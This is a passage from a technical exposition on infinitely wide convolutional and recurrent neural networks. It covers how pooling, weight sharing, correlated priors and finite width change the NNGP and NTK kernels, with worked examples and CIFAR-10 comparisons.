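A case small enough to check by hand has four pixels, filters one pixel wide, a linear activation, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and no biases. Let $x = (1,0,0,0)$ be an image with one bright pixel and $x' = (0,1,0,0)$ its shifted copy. A one-pixel filter does not mix positions, so $F_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = x_\alpha x'_{\alpha'}$ at any depth. Of the 16 products, only the one that pairs position 1 in $x$ with position 2 in $x'$ is nonzero.

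| Output layer | Weights | Kernel of $x$ with itself | Kernel of $x$ with $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | Shared | 1/4 | 0 |
| Flattened | Separate | 1/4 | 0 |
| Pooled | Shared | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Pooled | Separate | 1/16 | 0 |

To the flattened network, the image and its copy are unrelated. To the pooled network with shared weights, they are identical.

Filters that cover several pixels reduce the contrast. With three-pixel filters and one ReLU layer, the correlation between the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ is 0.21 for the flattened network, with or without weight sharing, and still exactly 1 for the pooled network with shared weights.

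Pooling without sharing gives a correlation of 0.58 in this case, an exception to a published rule. Novak and colleagues set $F_{\alpha\alpha'}$ to zero at unequal positions in a locally connected network, and conclude that pooling such a network gives the flattened kernel up to scaling. That is correct for activations with mean zero, such as the error function. But ReLU outputs have a positive mean, so the average product of two independent outputs is also positive. The pooled kernel of a locally connected ReLU network therefore differs from the flattened kernel, although it still uses only the covariances between $x$ and $x'$ at equal positions.

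On a ring, the pooled kernel $K^{\text{pool}}(x,x')$ is the average of $K^{\text{flat}}$ between $x$ and all $d$ shifted copies of $x'$. This is because comparing position $\alpha$ in $x$ with position $\alpha+s$ in $x'$ is the same as shifting $x'$ by $s$ pixels and comparing equal positions. In the four-pixel example, one shift gives 1/4 and the other three give 0, so the average is 1/16. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) show that global average pooling is equivalent to adding every shifted copy of the training images to the data, for both the NNGP and the NTK.

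### The convolutional neural tangent kernel

The kernels so far describe random networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding NTK for networks trained by gradient descent with fixed features.

A shared filter contributes to the output at every position, so its gradient is a sum over positions. The inner product of the gradients on $x$ and $x'$ is then a sum over pairs of positions. Each term is the product of a forward factor, which is the windowed average of $F$ from the recursion above, and a backward factor, which is the covariance between the backpropagated error signals at the two positions.

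The output layer sets the initial values of the backward factors. With a flattened output, error signals at different positions come from independent output weights, so their covariance starts at zero. With pooling, every position receives its signal from the same output weight, so all pairs of positions start with equal covariance. The backward pass then goes through the same filters as the forward pass and also preserves the displacement between positions. Therefore, with a flattened output, only pairs of equal positions contribute, so shared and separate weights give the same NTK as well as the same NNGP.

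Summing the contributions of all layers gives a recursion that runs forward alongside the one for $K$. Let $\dot F_{\alpha\alpha'} = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$, with the same Gaussian pair as before. For ReLU this is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$, where $\cos\theta$ is the correlation of $u$ and $v$. Then

$$\Theta^{\text{next}}_{\alpha\alpha'} = K^{\text{next}}_{\alpha\alpha'} + \sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} v_\beta\,\dot F_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta}\,\Theta_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta},$$

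starting from $\Theta = K$ in the first layer. To get the final kernel, replace $F_{\alpha\alpha'}$ by $F_{\alpha\alpha'} + \dot F_{\alpha\alpha'}\Theta_{\alpha\alpha'}$ in the formula for the flattened or pooled output. With filters one pixel wide and no biases, this reduces at each pair of positions to the fully connected recursion.

In the four-pixel example with a flattened output, the NTK between the image and its shifted copy is zero, so in the infinite-width limit a training step on one does not change the output on the other. With pooling, a step on either image changes both outputs equally.

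The derivation relies on one independence assumption, a form of the gradient independence assumption. Arora and colleagues start with an average over channels of the product of two error signals and two activation derivatives. They replace it with the average product of the error signals times the average product of the derivatives. They prove this step for fully connected ReLU networks and rely on Yang's 2019 paper for convolutional ones. With the usual random output weights, both output layers meet Yang's conditions.

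Published kernels can also differ because different layers are trained. In their pooled version, Arora and colleagues keep the first and last layers fixed because these have far fewer weights and would change proportionally more during training. Their recursion therefore starts from $\Theta = 0$ and omits the final $F_{\alpha\alpha'}$ term.

### Cost and sampling

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 positions. For a flattened output, each pair of images requires 1,024 covariances per layer, plus the variances at each position, which depend on only one image. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare the amount of computation to running the original network once with a single filter per layer. For a pooled output, each pair requires 1,024² covariances per layer, or about a million. The 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, so one layer of the pooled kernel requires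 about $1.3\times10^{15}$ covariances. Doubling the height and width of the images multiplies this number by 16. At 224 by 224 pixels, it would be 2,401 times as large.

Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can process one pair of images at a time and keep only the final number. For each pair, Arora and colleagues store one $d$-by-$d$ matrix and two lists of variances instead of a $2d$-by-$2d$ matrix. The remaining operations for ReLU act on each entry separately, which suits graphics processors. Novak and colleagues judged the exact pooled kernel impractical in 2018, but a year later Arora and colleagues computed the pooled NTK for all of CIFAR-10 and networks with up to 20 convolutional layers. The computation per pair still grows with the square of the number of pixels, and *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) calls it "extremely slow". That paper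 instead compresses each image into a vector, so that the dot product of two vectors approximates the kernel for that pair of images.

For kernels that are too expensive to compute exactly, or that have no known formula, Novak and colleagues propose a Monte Carlo estimate. Draw $M$ random networks with $n$ channels each, run all the images through them, and average the products of their activations. The estimate has two kinds of error:

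- **Noise.** For well-behaved nonlinearities such as ReLU, the variance is proportional to $1/(Mn)$. A hundred networks with 100 channels are therefore about as noisy as ten networks with 1,000.
- **Bias.** A finite network's average kernel can differ from the limit. Drawing more networks does not reduce this difference, but adding channels does. Novak and colleagues have no formula for the bias, but found it small compared with the noise in the settings they tried.

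They therefore treat $Mn$ as the effective sample size. Convergence was slower with shared weights than with separate ones, because a network that shares weights contains fewer independent random numbers. Predictions also became much worse when the number of sampled products was close to the rank of the kernel matrix, because the estimated matrix is then ill-conditioned and inverting it magnifies the errors.

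Sampling can fail badly for the NTK. Arora and colleagues built approximate kernels from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels and used them to tell airplanes from cars. Without pooling, the approximate kernels were about five percentage points less accurate than the exact ones. With pooling and six layers, accuracy fell from 95% with the exact kernel to 54% with the approximate one, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that pooled kernels give similar values for most pairs of images, so modest noise can hide the differences needed to classify them. Anyone using an estimate should therefore check it at several values of $Mn$, and at more than one $n$, before relying on its predictions.

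### Signals in very deep networks

A few months before the two Gaussian process papers, Xiao and colleagues had used the same covariance recursion to study how deep a plain convolutional network could be and still train. Very deep networks at the time depended on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or on batch normalization. It was unclear whether these techniques were essential or compensated for poor initial weights.

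Xiao and colleagues followed a single image through the layers. For tanh and many other activations, repeating the recursion leads to a fixed point, at which every position has the same variance $q^*$ and every pair of different positions has the same correlation. Averaging over a filter window leaves such a pattern unchanged, so the fixed point is the same as in a fully connected network. Its character depends on

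$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)^2], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,q^*),$$

which is the factor by which the mean squared gradient changes with each layer of the backward pass. Over 100 layers, $\chi_1 = 0.95$ shrinks it to 0.6% of its size and $\chi_1 = 1.05$ multiplies it by about 130. When $\chi_1$ is below 1, all positions also approach the same value in the forward pass, and when it is above 1 they become less correlated. Gradients keep a stable size only if $\chi_1 = 1$. ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases satisfies this condition, because its squared slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise.

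Novak and colleagues note that the kernel normally converges exponentially with depth to a fixed point, where it no longer distinguishes between inputs. When $\chi_1 = 1$, it converges only polynomially, so the kernels of deeper networks remain usable.

Unlike a fully connected layer, a convolutional layer averages covariances over the filter window, which blurs any spatial pattern in them. A uniform pattern survives, but finer ones fade. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with equal variances, acts on a ring of eight positions and $\chi_1 = 1$. Near the fixed point, a pattern with one cycle around the ring keeps about 80% of its size per layer, which leaves 11% after 10 layers and 0.002% after 50. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this fading explained why their deepest networks fitted the training images perfectly but did little better than fully connected networks on new ones.

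Their remedy was to give the central weight of each filter all the variance and start the others at zero. Each filter then initially acts on one pixel, as in the four-pixel example, and no pattern fades. Training can still change the zero weights.

They also replaced the independent Gaussian weights at the center with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector it multiplies. The condition $\chi_1 = 1$ keeps gradients stable only on average, so some directions can still grow while others shrink. Orthogonal weights, with a nearly linear activation such as tanh at small inputs, keep almost all directions close to their original size. In a test of 4,000-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 training steps, while one with Gaussian weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

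With both changes, called *Delta-Orthogonal initialization*, Xiao and colleagues trained a plain 10,000-layer tanh network to 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks did not need more passes through the data. Their derivation assumed that the preactivations were Gaussian and that the backward weights were independent of the forward ones. Novak and colleagues later proved the first assumption for Gaussian weights, and Yang justified using the second to compute gradient covariances at initialization.

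The extra depth brought little practical benefit, because accuracy on new images stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization, besides making deep networks trainable, probably also help define a better class of models.

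## What the convolutional limit loses, and attempts to restore it

Without pooling, an infinitely wide convolutional network has the same kernel as a locally connected one, so weight sharing, one of the main reasons for using convolution, makes no difference in the limit. In image classification experiments, trained networks agree with the limit in some cases and do better in others.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

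Novak and colleagues trained networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation, and compared them with the corresponding Gaussian processes. They tried many depths and initial variances for each type of model, and also many widths and learning rates for the networks. They used another 5,000 images to choose the best version of each type, then tested it on 10,000 more. The main comparison includes only networks that classify every training image correctly, because those that misclassify some no longer correspond to the Gaussian process. The table gives the percentage of errors on the test images.

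| Architecture | Gaussian process | Trained network, perfect fit required | Trained network, no such requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06 | 45.52 | 44.73 |
| Convolutional, flattened output | 32.86 | 24.76 | 17.64 |
| Convolutional, pooled output | 22.57 | 14.85 | 15.65 |

The pooled Gaussian process is a single eight-layer ReLU model that Novak and colleagues added after publication, so a wider search might have found a better one.

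Among the Gaussian processes, replacing full connections with small filters lowers error by 8 percentage points. The gain comes from *locality*, meaning that each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. Weight sharing cannot explain it, because a locally connected network, which does not share weights, has the same kernel. Pooling lowers error by another 10 points, both for the Gaussian processes and for the perfectly fitted networks. With or without pooling, these convolutional networks beat their Gaussian processes by about 8 points, while the fully connected network does worse than its Gaussian process.

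Weight sharing produces that 8-point gap only in ReLU networks trained with a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, the best perfectly fitted network without pooling had an error of 33.31%, almost the same as the Gaussian process. Networks that used the error function instead of ReLU did no better at any learning rate. Dropping the requirement of a perfect fit brought the best network without pooling to within 3 points of the pooled ones, but barely changed the fully connected result. Training can therefore recover most of the accuracy that pooling adds.

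In a separate experiment, Novak and colleagues included locally connected networks. All the models had eight ReLU layers and the same initial variances. The trained locally connected network performed about as well as its Gaussian process, and pooling made almost no difference to the network's performance. The trained convolutional network did much better than both. However, it had 1,024 channels and the locally connected network had 32, so weight sharing was not the only difference between them. These channel counts gave the two networks roughly the same number of weights, because the locally connected network had a separate filter at each of 1,024 positions.

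Sharing filters mattered less in a smaller experiment by Novak and colleagues. They trained networks with three hidden layers and error-function activations on 500 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, varying the number of channels from 1 to 4,096 and retuning the training each time. Without pooling, networks with shared filters and networks with separate filters both improved as they grew wider, approaching the accuracy of their common Gaussian process limit.

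Theory also suggests that most of the benefit of convolutional structure in kernel methods comes from locality. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* finds that the test error of convolutional kernels is proportional to $P^{-\beta}$ for a training set of size $P$. Its heuristic calculations show that locality determines $\beta$ and translation invariance does not. This fits the equivalence between pooling and adding shifted copies of the training images, since adding them multiplies the data by a fixed factor, which lowers the error without changing $\beta$.

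Kernels have improved since, but trained networks are still well ahead. In 2019, Arora and colleagues reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the pooled NTK, about six points below trained networks of the same architecture without batch normalization. Later that year, Li and colleagues used local averaging, mirrored images and a preprocessing step to reach 89% with a convolutional NNGP kernel, matching AlexNet, a trained network from 2012. Trained networks now exceed 99%, helped by pretraining on larger image collections.

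### Why training benefits from sharing

In the Gaussian process limit, only the output weights adapt to the data. With a flattened output, each random filter has a separate output weight at every position. If a filter is useful in the upper left corner, only its output weight there grows, so it makes no difference whether the lower right corner uses the same random filter or a different one.

In the NTK limit, training changes the filters, and because they are shared, each change applies at every position. But a change caused by one position affects the output at another through an independent output weight, which is as likely to be negative as positive. These effects cancel when summed over many channels.

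They need not cancel in a network whose features change substantially. If a filter responds to wheels, for example, training can raise its output weights wherever wheels appear, so these weights become correlated. A change that improves the filter at one position then tends to help at the others. Novak and colleagues conjecture that equivariance, meaning that a shifted image gives shifted hidden layers, contributes to the advantage of trained networks. They leave open how much of this advantage comes from finite width and how much from stochastic gradient descent.

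### Correlated weights

In *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021) argue that the effect of weight sharing disappears because the usual prior makes all weights independent, not because the width is infinite. They therefore propose using a prior with correlated weights.

Suppose that two weights in the same filter, at offsets $\beta$ and $\beta'$, have covariance $\sigma_w^2 C_{\beta\beta'}/n$, where $n$ is the number of channels. Weights that connect different pairs of channels stay independent, so the central limit argument still works. The kernel recursion now has two sums over offsets:

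$$K^{\text{next}}_{\alpha\alpha'} = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta,\beta'} C_{\beta\beta'}\,F_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta'}.$$

If $C$ is diagonal, the recursion reduces to the earlier one. If all entries of $C$ are equal, each filter is constant across its window, so it averages the window and multiplies the result by a random number. Varying the correlations therefore interpolates between independent weights and average pooling.

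The same change also works in a flattened output layer. In the four-pixel example, with one-pixel filters and a linear activation, let the output weights at any two different positions have correlation $c$. The network's outputs on the bright pixel and on its shifted copy also have correlation $c$. Setting $c=0$ gives the flattened kernel, and $c=1$ gives the pooled one, up to scale. If the correlation instead falls with distance, small shifts change the output less than large ones.

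Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk tested the infinitely wide network at different levels of correlation and found that intermediate levels performed best. A likely reason is that an object's position carries some information about its class, which full pooling discards.

With this improvement, the kernel takes more computation. Correlated weights mix covariances at different displacements, so the calculation requires all $d^2$ pairs of positions even when the output is flattened.

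Trained networks do have correlated filters. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examines the 3-by-3 filters of a 20-layer residual network from ten training runs on CIFAR-10. Weights within a filter were clearly correlated, especially between neighboring pixels, while different channels showed no sign of correlation. The correlated prior assumes this same pattern. However, a prior fixes the amount of correlation without using any labels, while training can adjust it to the task.

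### How data change the kernel when channels are finite

The infinite-width limit holds the number of training images fixed as the number of channels grows. In a different limit, both numbers grow together at a fixed ratio. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to study Bayesian networks with one hidden layer. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and the theory describes their distribution given the training data.

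Divide the image into $m$ patches, and let $K^{ij}(x,x')$ be the average product of a channel's activations at patch $i$ of $x$ and patch $j$ of $x'$. In this limit, Aiudi and colleagues find that predictions still follow the usual formulas for a Gaussian process, but with a kernel that depends on the data. They call the change *renormalization*. Apart from constant factors, the kernels are:

| Hidden layer | Infinite width | Finite ratio of width to data |
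|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $K$ | $Q\,K$ |
| Locally connected | $\sum_i K^{ii}$ | $\sum_i Q_i K^{ii}$ |
| Convolutional | $\sum_i K^{ii}$ | $\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}K^{ij}$ |

The training data determine the coefficients $Q$. A fully connected layer has only one coefficient, which multiplies the whole kernel, just as changing the prior variance of the output weights would. So for any finite fully connected network in this theory, some infinitely wide network with a suitable prior generalizes at least as well.

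With four patches, a locally connected layer has four coefficients and a convolutional layer has ten, because $Q_{ij}=Q_{ji}$. The six extra coefficients are for pairs of different patches, which separate filters cannot compare here. The convolutional kernel equals that of a random network whose output weights at patches $i$ and $j$ have covariance $Q_{ij}$ (in units of the prior variance). Setting $Q$ to the identity matrix gives the flattened kernel, and setting it to a matrix of ones gives the pooled kernel up to scale. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk choose such correlations in advance, whereas here they are determined by the labels.

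For networks with many more channels than images, Aiudi and colleagues solve for the coefficients approximately. If the training labels are noise-free and the output weights have unit prior variance, then

$$Q_{ij} \approx \delta_{ij} + \frac{1}{nm}\left[\tilde y^{\top}K^{ij}\tilde y - \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(K^{ij}\bar K^{-1}\right)\right],\qquad \tilde y = \bar K^{-1}y.$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the vector of training labels, and $\bar K$ is the infinite-width kernel matrix of the training images, including the factor $1/m$. The first term in the brackets is large when patch $i$ of some images resembles patch $j$ of others with similar labels. The trace is the average value of that term for labels drawn from the infinite-width Gaussian process. The kernel therefore changes only to the extent that the actual labels differ from what we would expect in the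 limit.

Two images of two pixels each, $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(0,1)$, show the effect. Let the network have 20 channels, one-pixel filters, a linear activation and unit prior variances. In the infinite-width limit the kernel between the images is 0. If both have the label 1, then $Q_{12}\approx 0.1$ and the kernel rises to 0.05, about a tenth of each image's kernel with itself. If the labels are 1 and −1, then $Q_{12}\approx -0.1$ and the kernel drops to −0.05. A pooled network would treat the images as identical in both cases. (The theory assumes many images, but calculating the posterior directly gives the same first-order answer here.)

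Aiudi and colleagues tested the contrast by measuring how training changes the similarity of hidden representations. They used random inputs labeled by a linear rule and increased the number of examples and the width together. In fully connected networks the variance of the changes fell as the inverse square of the width, while in convolutional networks it did not shrink. They trained these networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so the prediction held outside the Bayesian setting. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* likewise finds that the average kernel of each layer deviates from its infinite-width value only by order one over the width.

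They also trained networks to separate cars from planes, using 500 grayscale CIFAR-10 images. When the filter was as large as the image, which makes the network fully connected, the test loss fell steadily with width toward its infinite-width value. With smaller filters, the test loss was lowest at about 50 channels and rose toward its infinite-width value as more were added.

The derivation is not rigorous, because it uses an informal central limit argument to treat sums over the inputs as Gaussian. That argument suggests that patch size should grow with the training set while the number of patches stays fixed, whereas a 3-by-3 filter on a large image has small patches and many of them. The calculation also assumes a single hidden layer and an odd activation, such as tanh.

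### How the filters themselves adapt

The coefficients $Q_{ij}$ describe how the network combines patches. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023), in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*, calculated how the filters change. They trained networks by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, a procedure that eventually samples from the Bayesian posterior. Their central approximation is that the preactivations of a wide trained network remain nearly Gaussian even when their covariances change greatly. This gives equations for the covariances of all the layers, in which each layer's covariance depends on those of the layers before and after it.

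The simplest case is a convolutional network with one hidden layer and inputs made of 20 patches, each with 64 coordinates. The inputs are random, and the target depends on each patch only through its component in a fixed direction $w^*$. Before training, the filters vary equally in all directions. Training multiplies their variance along $w^*$ by

$$\frac{1}{1-\chi},\qquad \chi \propto \frac{P^2}{n}\times(\text{mean squared training error}),$$

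where $P$ is the number of training examples, and leaves the variance in other directions unchanged. At $\chi=0.5$ the variance along $w^*$ doubles. Because $\chi$ contains $P^2$, it can be large even for a network with hundreds of channels and a small training error.

Sharing strengthens this effect because each filter acts on all 20 patches, and the patches' pulls along $w^*$ add up. Under the same equations, if every patch had a separate filter, the average pull on each filter would be 20 times weaker for the same training error.

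Seroussi and colleagues compared the theory with networks trained on 800 and 1,600 examples. The predictions matched the measured errors well, even where the network's root mean squared test error was about half that of the Gaussian process. A first-order correction to the infinite-width limit would fail here because it would compute $\chi$ from the Gaussian process's training error, which for 1,600 examples gives $\chi\approx 633/n$. The variance along $w^*$ would grow 94-fold with 640 channels and be negative with 320. In the full theory, the training error falls as the filters adapt, which keeps $\chi$ below 1.

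By contrast, they found that fully connected networks with the usual output-layer scaling learn features appreciably only with a handful of neurons per layer, too few for the theory to apply. Scaling the output down, as in mean-field training, lets wide fully connected networks learn features too.

They then tested the Gaussian approximation on a five-layer convolutional network with ReLU, pooling and 256 channels, trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Training strongly changed the distributions of preactivations, but most stayed close to Gaussian, except along the leading directions in the first two layers. Correlations between channels and between layers were mostly around 0.001. These measurements support the approximation in a more realistic network but do not test whether the theory predicts the network's accuracy.

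Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory of Aiudi and colleagues to deep networks. They approximated the random kernel of each finite layer by a *Wishart matrix*, the sample covariance of a finite number of Gaussian vectors. A fully connected network with one output then needs at most one coefficient per hidden layer, while a convolutional network renormalizes its local kernels layer by layer. The theory agreed well overall with simulations of up to about ten layers and a thousand training examples, but discrepancies appeared when the depth and the training set were both large.

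### Baseline or missing ingredient

One way to read these results is that the limit is a good baseline, because it shows how well an architecture performs with fixed features, and the remaining gap measures what training adds. On CIFAR-10 that gap is about 8 points for convolutional networks that fit the data perfectly, and it nearly disappears when the learning rate is small. Fortuin also notes that on small datasets a kernel method using the NTK can outperform the network it came from.

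The other reading, that the limit omits what makes convolution work, is right about the standard limit with a flattened output. Weight sharing has no effect in that limit, so the gap between it and a trained network combines the benefit of sharing with every other benefit of training. A pooled or correlated kernel is a fairer baseline because it includes some of what sharing can do. But even the pooled kernel uses the same similarity between positions for every task, and the finite-channel theories suggest that learning this similarity is part of the advantage of real networks.

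A new architecture can be checked by comparing its kernel with that of its untied copy. If the two are equal, the limit cannot explain any difference that sharing makes after training. Such a difference does not prove that sharing has to be built in, however. In *Data driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained fully connected networks on translation-invariant inputs and found that they developed localized filters that tiled the input, matching those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The effect depended on non-Gaussian local structure in the inputs, such as the sharp edges in natural images, so a theory that keeps only the covariances of the inputs would not predict it.

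## When the same matrix is applied at every step

The untied copy of a recurrent network is an ordinary feedforward network with one layer per step. A simple recurrent network has the same infinite-width limit as its untied copy if the number of steps is fixed and the network gives one output at the end. Gated and residual recurrent networks generally do not. At any finite width, even a simple recurrent network departs from its limit if it runs long enough. A linear one with 1,024 neurons does so after a few dozen steps.

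### Why sharing drops out of simple recurrences

Let $h_t$ be the vector of preactivations at step $t$, so that

$$h_t = W\phi(h_{t-1}) + U\xi_t + b.$$

The entries of $U$ have variance $\sigma_u^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each input $\xi_t$. Let $K_{t,r}(x,x')$ be the covariance between a neuron's preactivation at step $t$ on sequence $x$ and its preactivation at step $r$ on sequence $x'$. The covariance rule gives

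$$K_{t,r}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)] + \sigma_u^2\,\frac{\xi_t\cdot\xi'_r}{d} + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the Gaussian preactivations at steps $t-1$ and $r-1$. Both step numbers drop by one, so the gap between them never changes, just as a convolution preserves the displacement between two positions. Covariances at equal steps therefore depend only on earlier covariances at equal steps. The untied copy obeys the same equation at equal steps, because there too a single matrix multiplies the states of both sequences. An output layer that reads only the last step uses nothing else, so the two networks have the same NNGP.

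Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, derived both limits in one calculation, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. Their equations for the two architectures differ in one factor, which sets the covariance between different steps to zero in the feedforward network and leaves it unchanged in the recurrent one.

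In some recurrent networks that covariance is zero. Suppose the only input arrives at step 0 and there is no bias. The preactivation at step 0 is uncorrelated with all later ones because $U$ and $W$ are independent. If two preactivations $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, they are independent in the limit, so the covariance one step later is $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(v)]$. This is zero if $\phi$ is odd, as tanh is, because both means are then zero. By induction, preactivations at different steps are all uncorrelated, so their joint distribution is the same as in the untied copy.

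With ReLU, the mean activations are positive and the steps become correlated. For $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the preactivation at step 1 has correlation 0.318 with every later preactivation, and the one at step 2 has correlation 0.494. These correlations keep rising toward 1 at later steps, and they match the correlations between two perpendicular inputs at successive layers of a deep ReLU network. A constant bias or related inputs also create correlations. Segadlo and colleagues confirmed the predicted correlations in simulated ReLU networks with 2,000 neurons and 30 steps.

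Yang stated a stronger equivalence, for functions of all the steps jointly, and derived it by setting the covariances between steps to zero. With ReLU or a constant bias, this contradicts the covariance rule. The equivalence at single steps holds for simple recurrent networks in general, but the joint version needs conditions like those for tanh above. The difference matters if the output layer applies the same weights at several steps, for instance by averaging the states over time. The kernel then depends on the covariances between steps, just as pooling in a convolutional network makes it depend on the covariances between positions.

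### Training, and sequences of different lengths

The equivalence extends to training with fixed features. *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that tied and untied networks have the same NTK for sequences of equal length. It also proved that gradient descent changes this kernel only by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in wide enough simple recurrent networks.

As in the convolutional NTK, each pair of uses of the shared matrix contributes a forward covariance times a backward one, here the covariance $B_{t,r}$ between the error signals at steps $t$ and $r$. The output layer sends its error signal only to the last step, and each further step back multiplies it by $W^\top$, which produces a vector uncorrelated with the error signals at later steps. For two sequences of length $T$, only the pairs with equal steps survive:

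$$\Theta(x,x') = K_{\text{out}}(x,x') + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_{t,t}(x,x')\,K_{t,t}(x,x'),$$

where $K_{\text{out}}$ is the NNGP kernel of the output. Every term is the same in the untied copy. In simulations with sequences of five steps, Alemohammad and colleagues found that tied and untied networks approached the common kernel at similar rates.

When two sequences differ in length, their error signals pair up counting back from the last step. The kernel then needs forward covariances between steps at different positions from the start. The recurrent network has these covariances, but an untied copy uses unrelated matrices at those steps, so its kernel does not depend on how well the contents of the two sequences match.

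This distinction helps in reading the experiments. On 56 small collections of time series, classifiers using the recurrent kernel averaged 80.2% accuracy, against 77.7% for the NTK of a fully connected network and 69.5% for trained gated networks. Sequences within a collection all had the same length, so the untied copy would have given the same kernel. Weight sharing cannot explain the advantage over the fully connected NTK, which probably comes from reading the series one step at a time. In a second experiment the kernels had to predict the next value of a series from windows of varying length. The recurrent kernel beat the others, which needed padding with zeros, and its lead grew as the lengths varied more. (On Google's stock price, simply repeating the previous day's value beat all the kernels.)

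### Gates and residual connections

Weight sharing changes the limit when a state adds up products from several steps, because the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms. Gated networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), have such a state. At each step, an LSTM scales its old memory by one gate and adds new content through another.

Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz used the untied equations as an approximation for recurrent networks in 2018. According to Yang, they found it excellent for simple networks but less so for gated ones. A calculation that includes the weight sharing is much more accurate. Yang ran LSTMs with 1,000 neurons for 100 steps and propagated gradients back through the last 20, and the curves for the predicted and average measured gradient norms were indistinguishable.

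The simplest exception is a residual network that uses the same matrix in every layer:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + W\phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Take a linear activation and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, and let the *energy* of a state be the mean square of its coordinates, with energy 1 at the start. After one step the energy is 2, with or without sharing. After two steps,

$$h_2 = h_0 + 2Wh_0 + W^2h_0.$$

In the infinite-width limit, $h_0$, $Wh_0$ and $W^2h_0$ are uncorrelated and each has energy 1. Since $Wh_0$ appears with coefficient 2, the total energy is $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$. In the untied copy, two uncorrelated vectors $W_1h_0$ and $W_2h_0$ replace $2Wh_0$ and contribute 2 instead of 4, so the total is 4. After $t$ steps the energy is $\binom{2t}{t}$ with sharing and $2^t$ without, which at ten steps gives 184,756 and 1,024. Increasing the width does not remove this difference.

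A nonlinear activation rules out this expansion, but Yang gives a recursion that handles any activation. It tracks the covariance $K_{l,m}$ between $h_l$ and $h_m$, along with the covariance $C_{l,m}$ between $h_l$ and $W\phi(h_m)$:

$$\begin{aligned} C_{l,m} &= C_{l-1,m} + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h_{l-1})\phi(h_m)],\\ K_{l,m} &= K_{l,m-1} + C_{l,m-1}, \end{aligned}$$

starting from $C_{0,m} = 0$ and $K_{0,m} = K_{0,0}$. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the energy after two steps is 6.14 with sharing and 4 without. Tanh does not remove the difference here, because the residual connection itself makes successive states correlated.

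### When the number of steps grows with the width

All these results fix the number of steps and then take the width to infinity. Sequence models often run for thousands of steps, so it matters how wide a network has to be for the limit to be a good approximation at a given length.

Segadlo and colleagues calculated how much the energy of the last state varies between random networks of large but finite width $n$. To leading order, the variance is $1/n$ times a sum over the $L$ layers of a feedforward network, or over the $L^2$ pairs of steps in a recurrent one. If signals neither grow nor fade and the terms are of similar size, the variance becomes large at $L \approx n$ for the feedforward network and at $L \approx \sqrt{n}$ for the recurrent one. This is an extrapolation, because the calculation holds $L$ fixed. Segadlo and colleagues used smaller weights in their simulations, so early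 contributions faded and the variance leveled off, but the recurrent networks still fluctuated more than the feedforward ones at every width tested.

Mariia Seleznova settled the matter for linear recurrences in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, published in May 2026. The network repeats $h_k = Wh_{k-1}$, starting from a random input with energy 1. The entries of $W$ are complex Gaussians with variance $1/n$, the choice that keeps the energy constant in the infinite-width limit. (Complex weights are common in modern linear recurrences, since complex eigenvalues conveniently represent oscillations.) At any width, the expected energy after $k$ steps is exactly

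$$Q_{n,k} = \frac{n}{(k+1)(k+2)}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Bigl(1+\frac{j}{n}\Bigr) - \prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Bigl(1-\frac{j}{n}\Bigr)\right].$$

Its behavior depends on how $k$ compares with $\sqrt{n}$:

- **Well below $\sqrt{n}$ steps**, the energy approaches 1, as the width limit predicts.
- **At $c\sqrt{n}$ steps**, it approaches $\dfrac{2}{c^2}\sinh\!\left(\dfrac{c^2}{2}\right)$, which is greater than 1 for every positive $c$.
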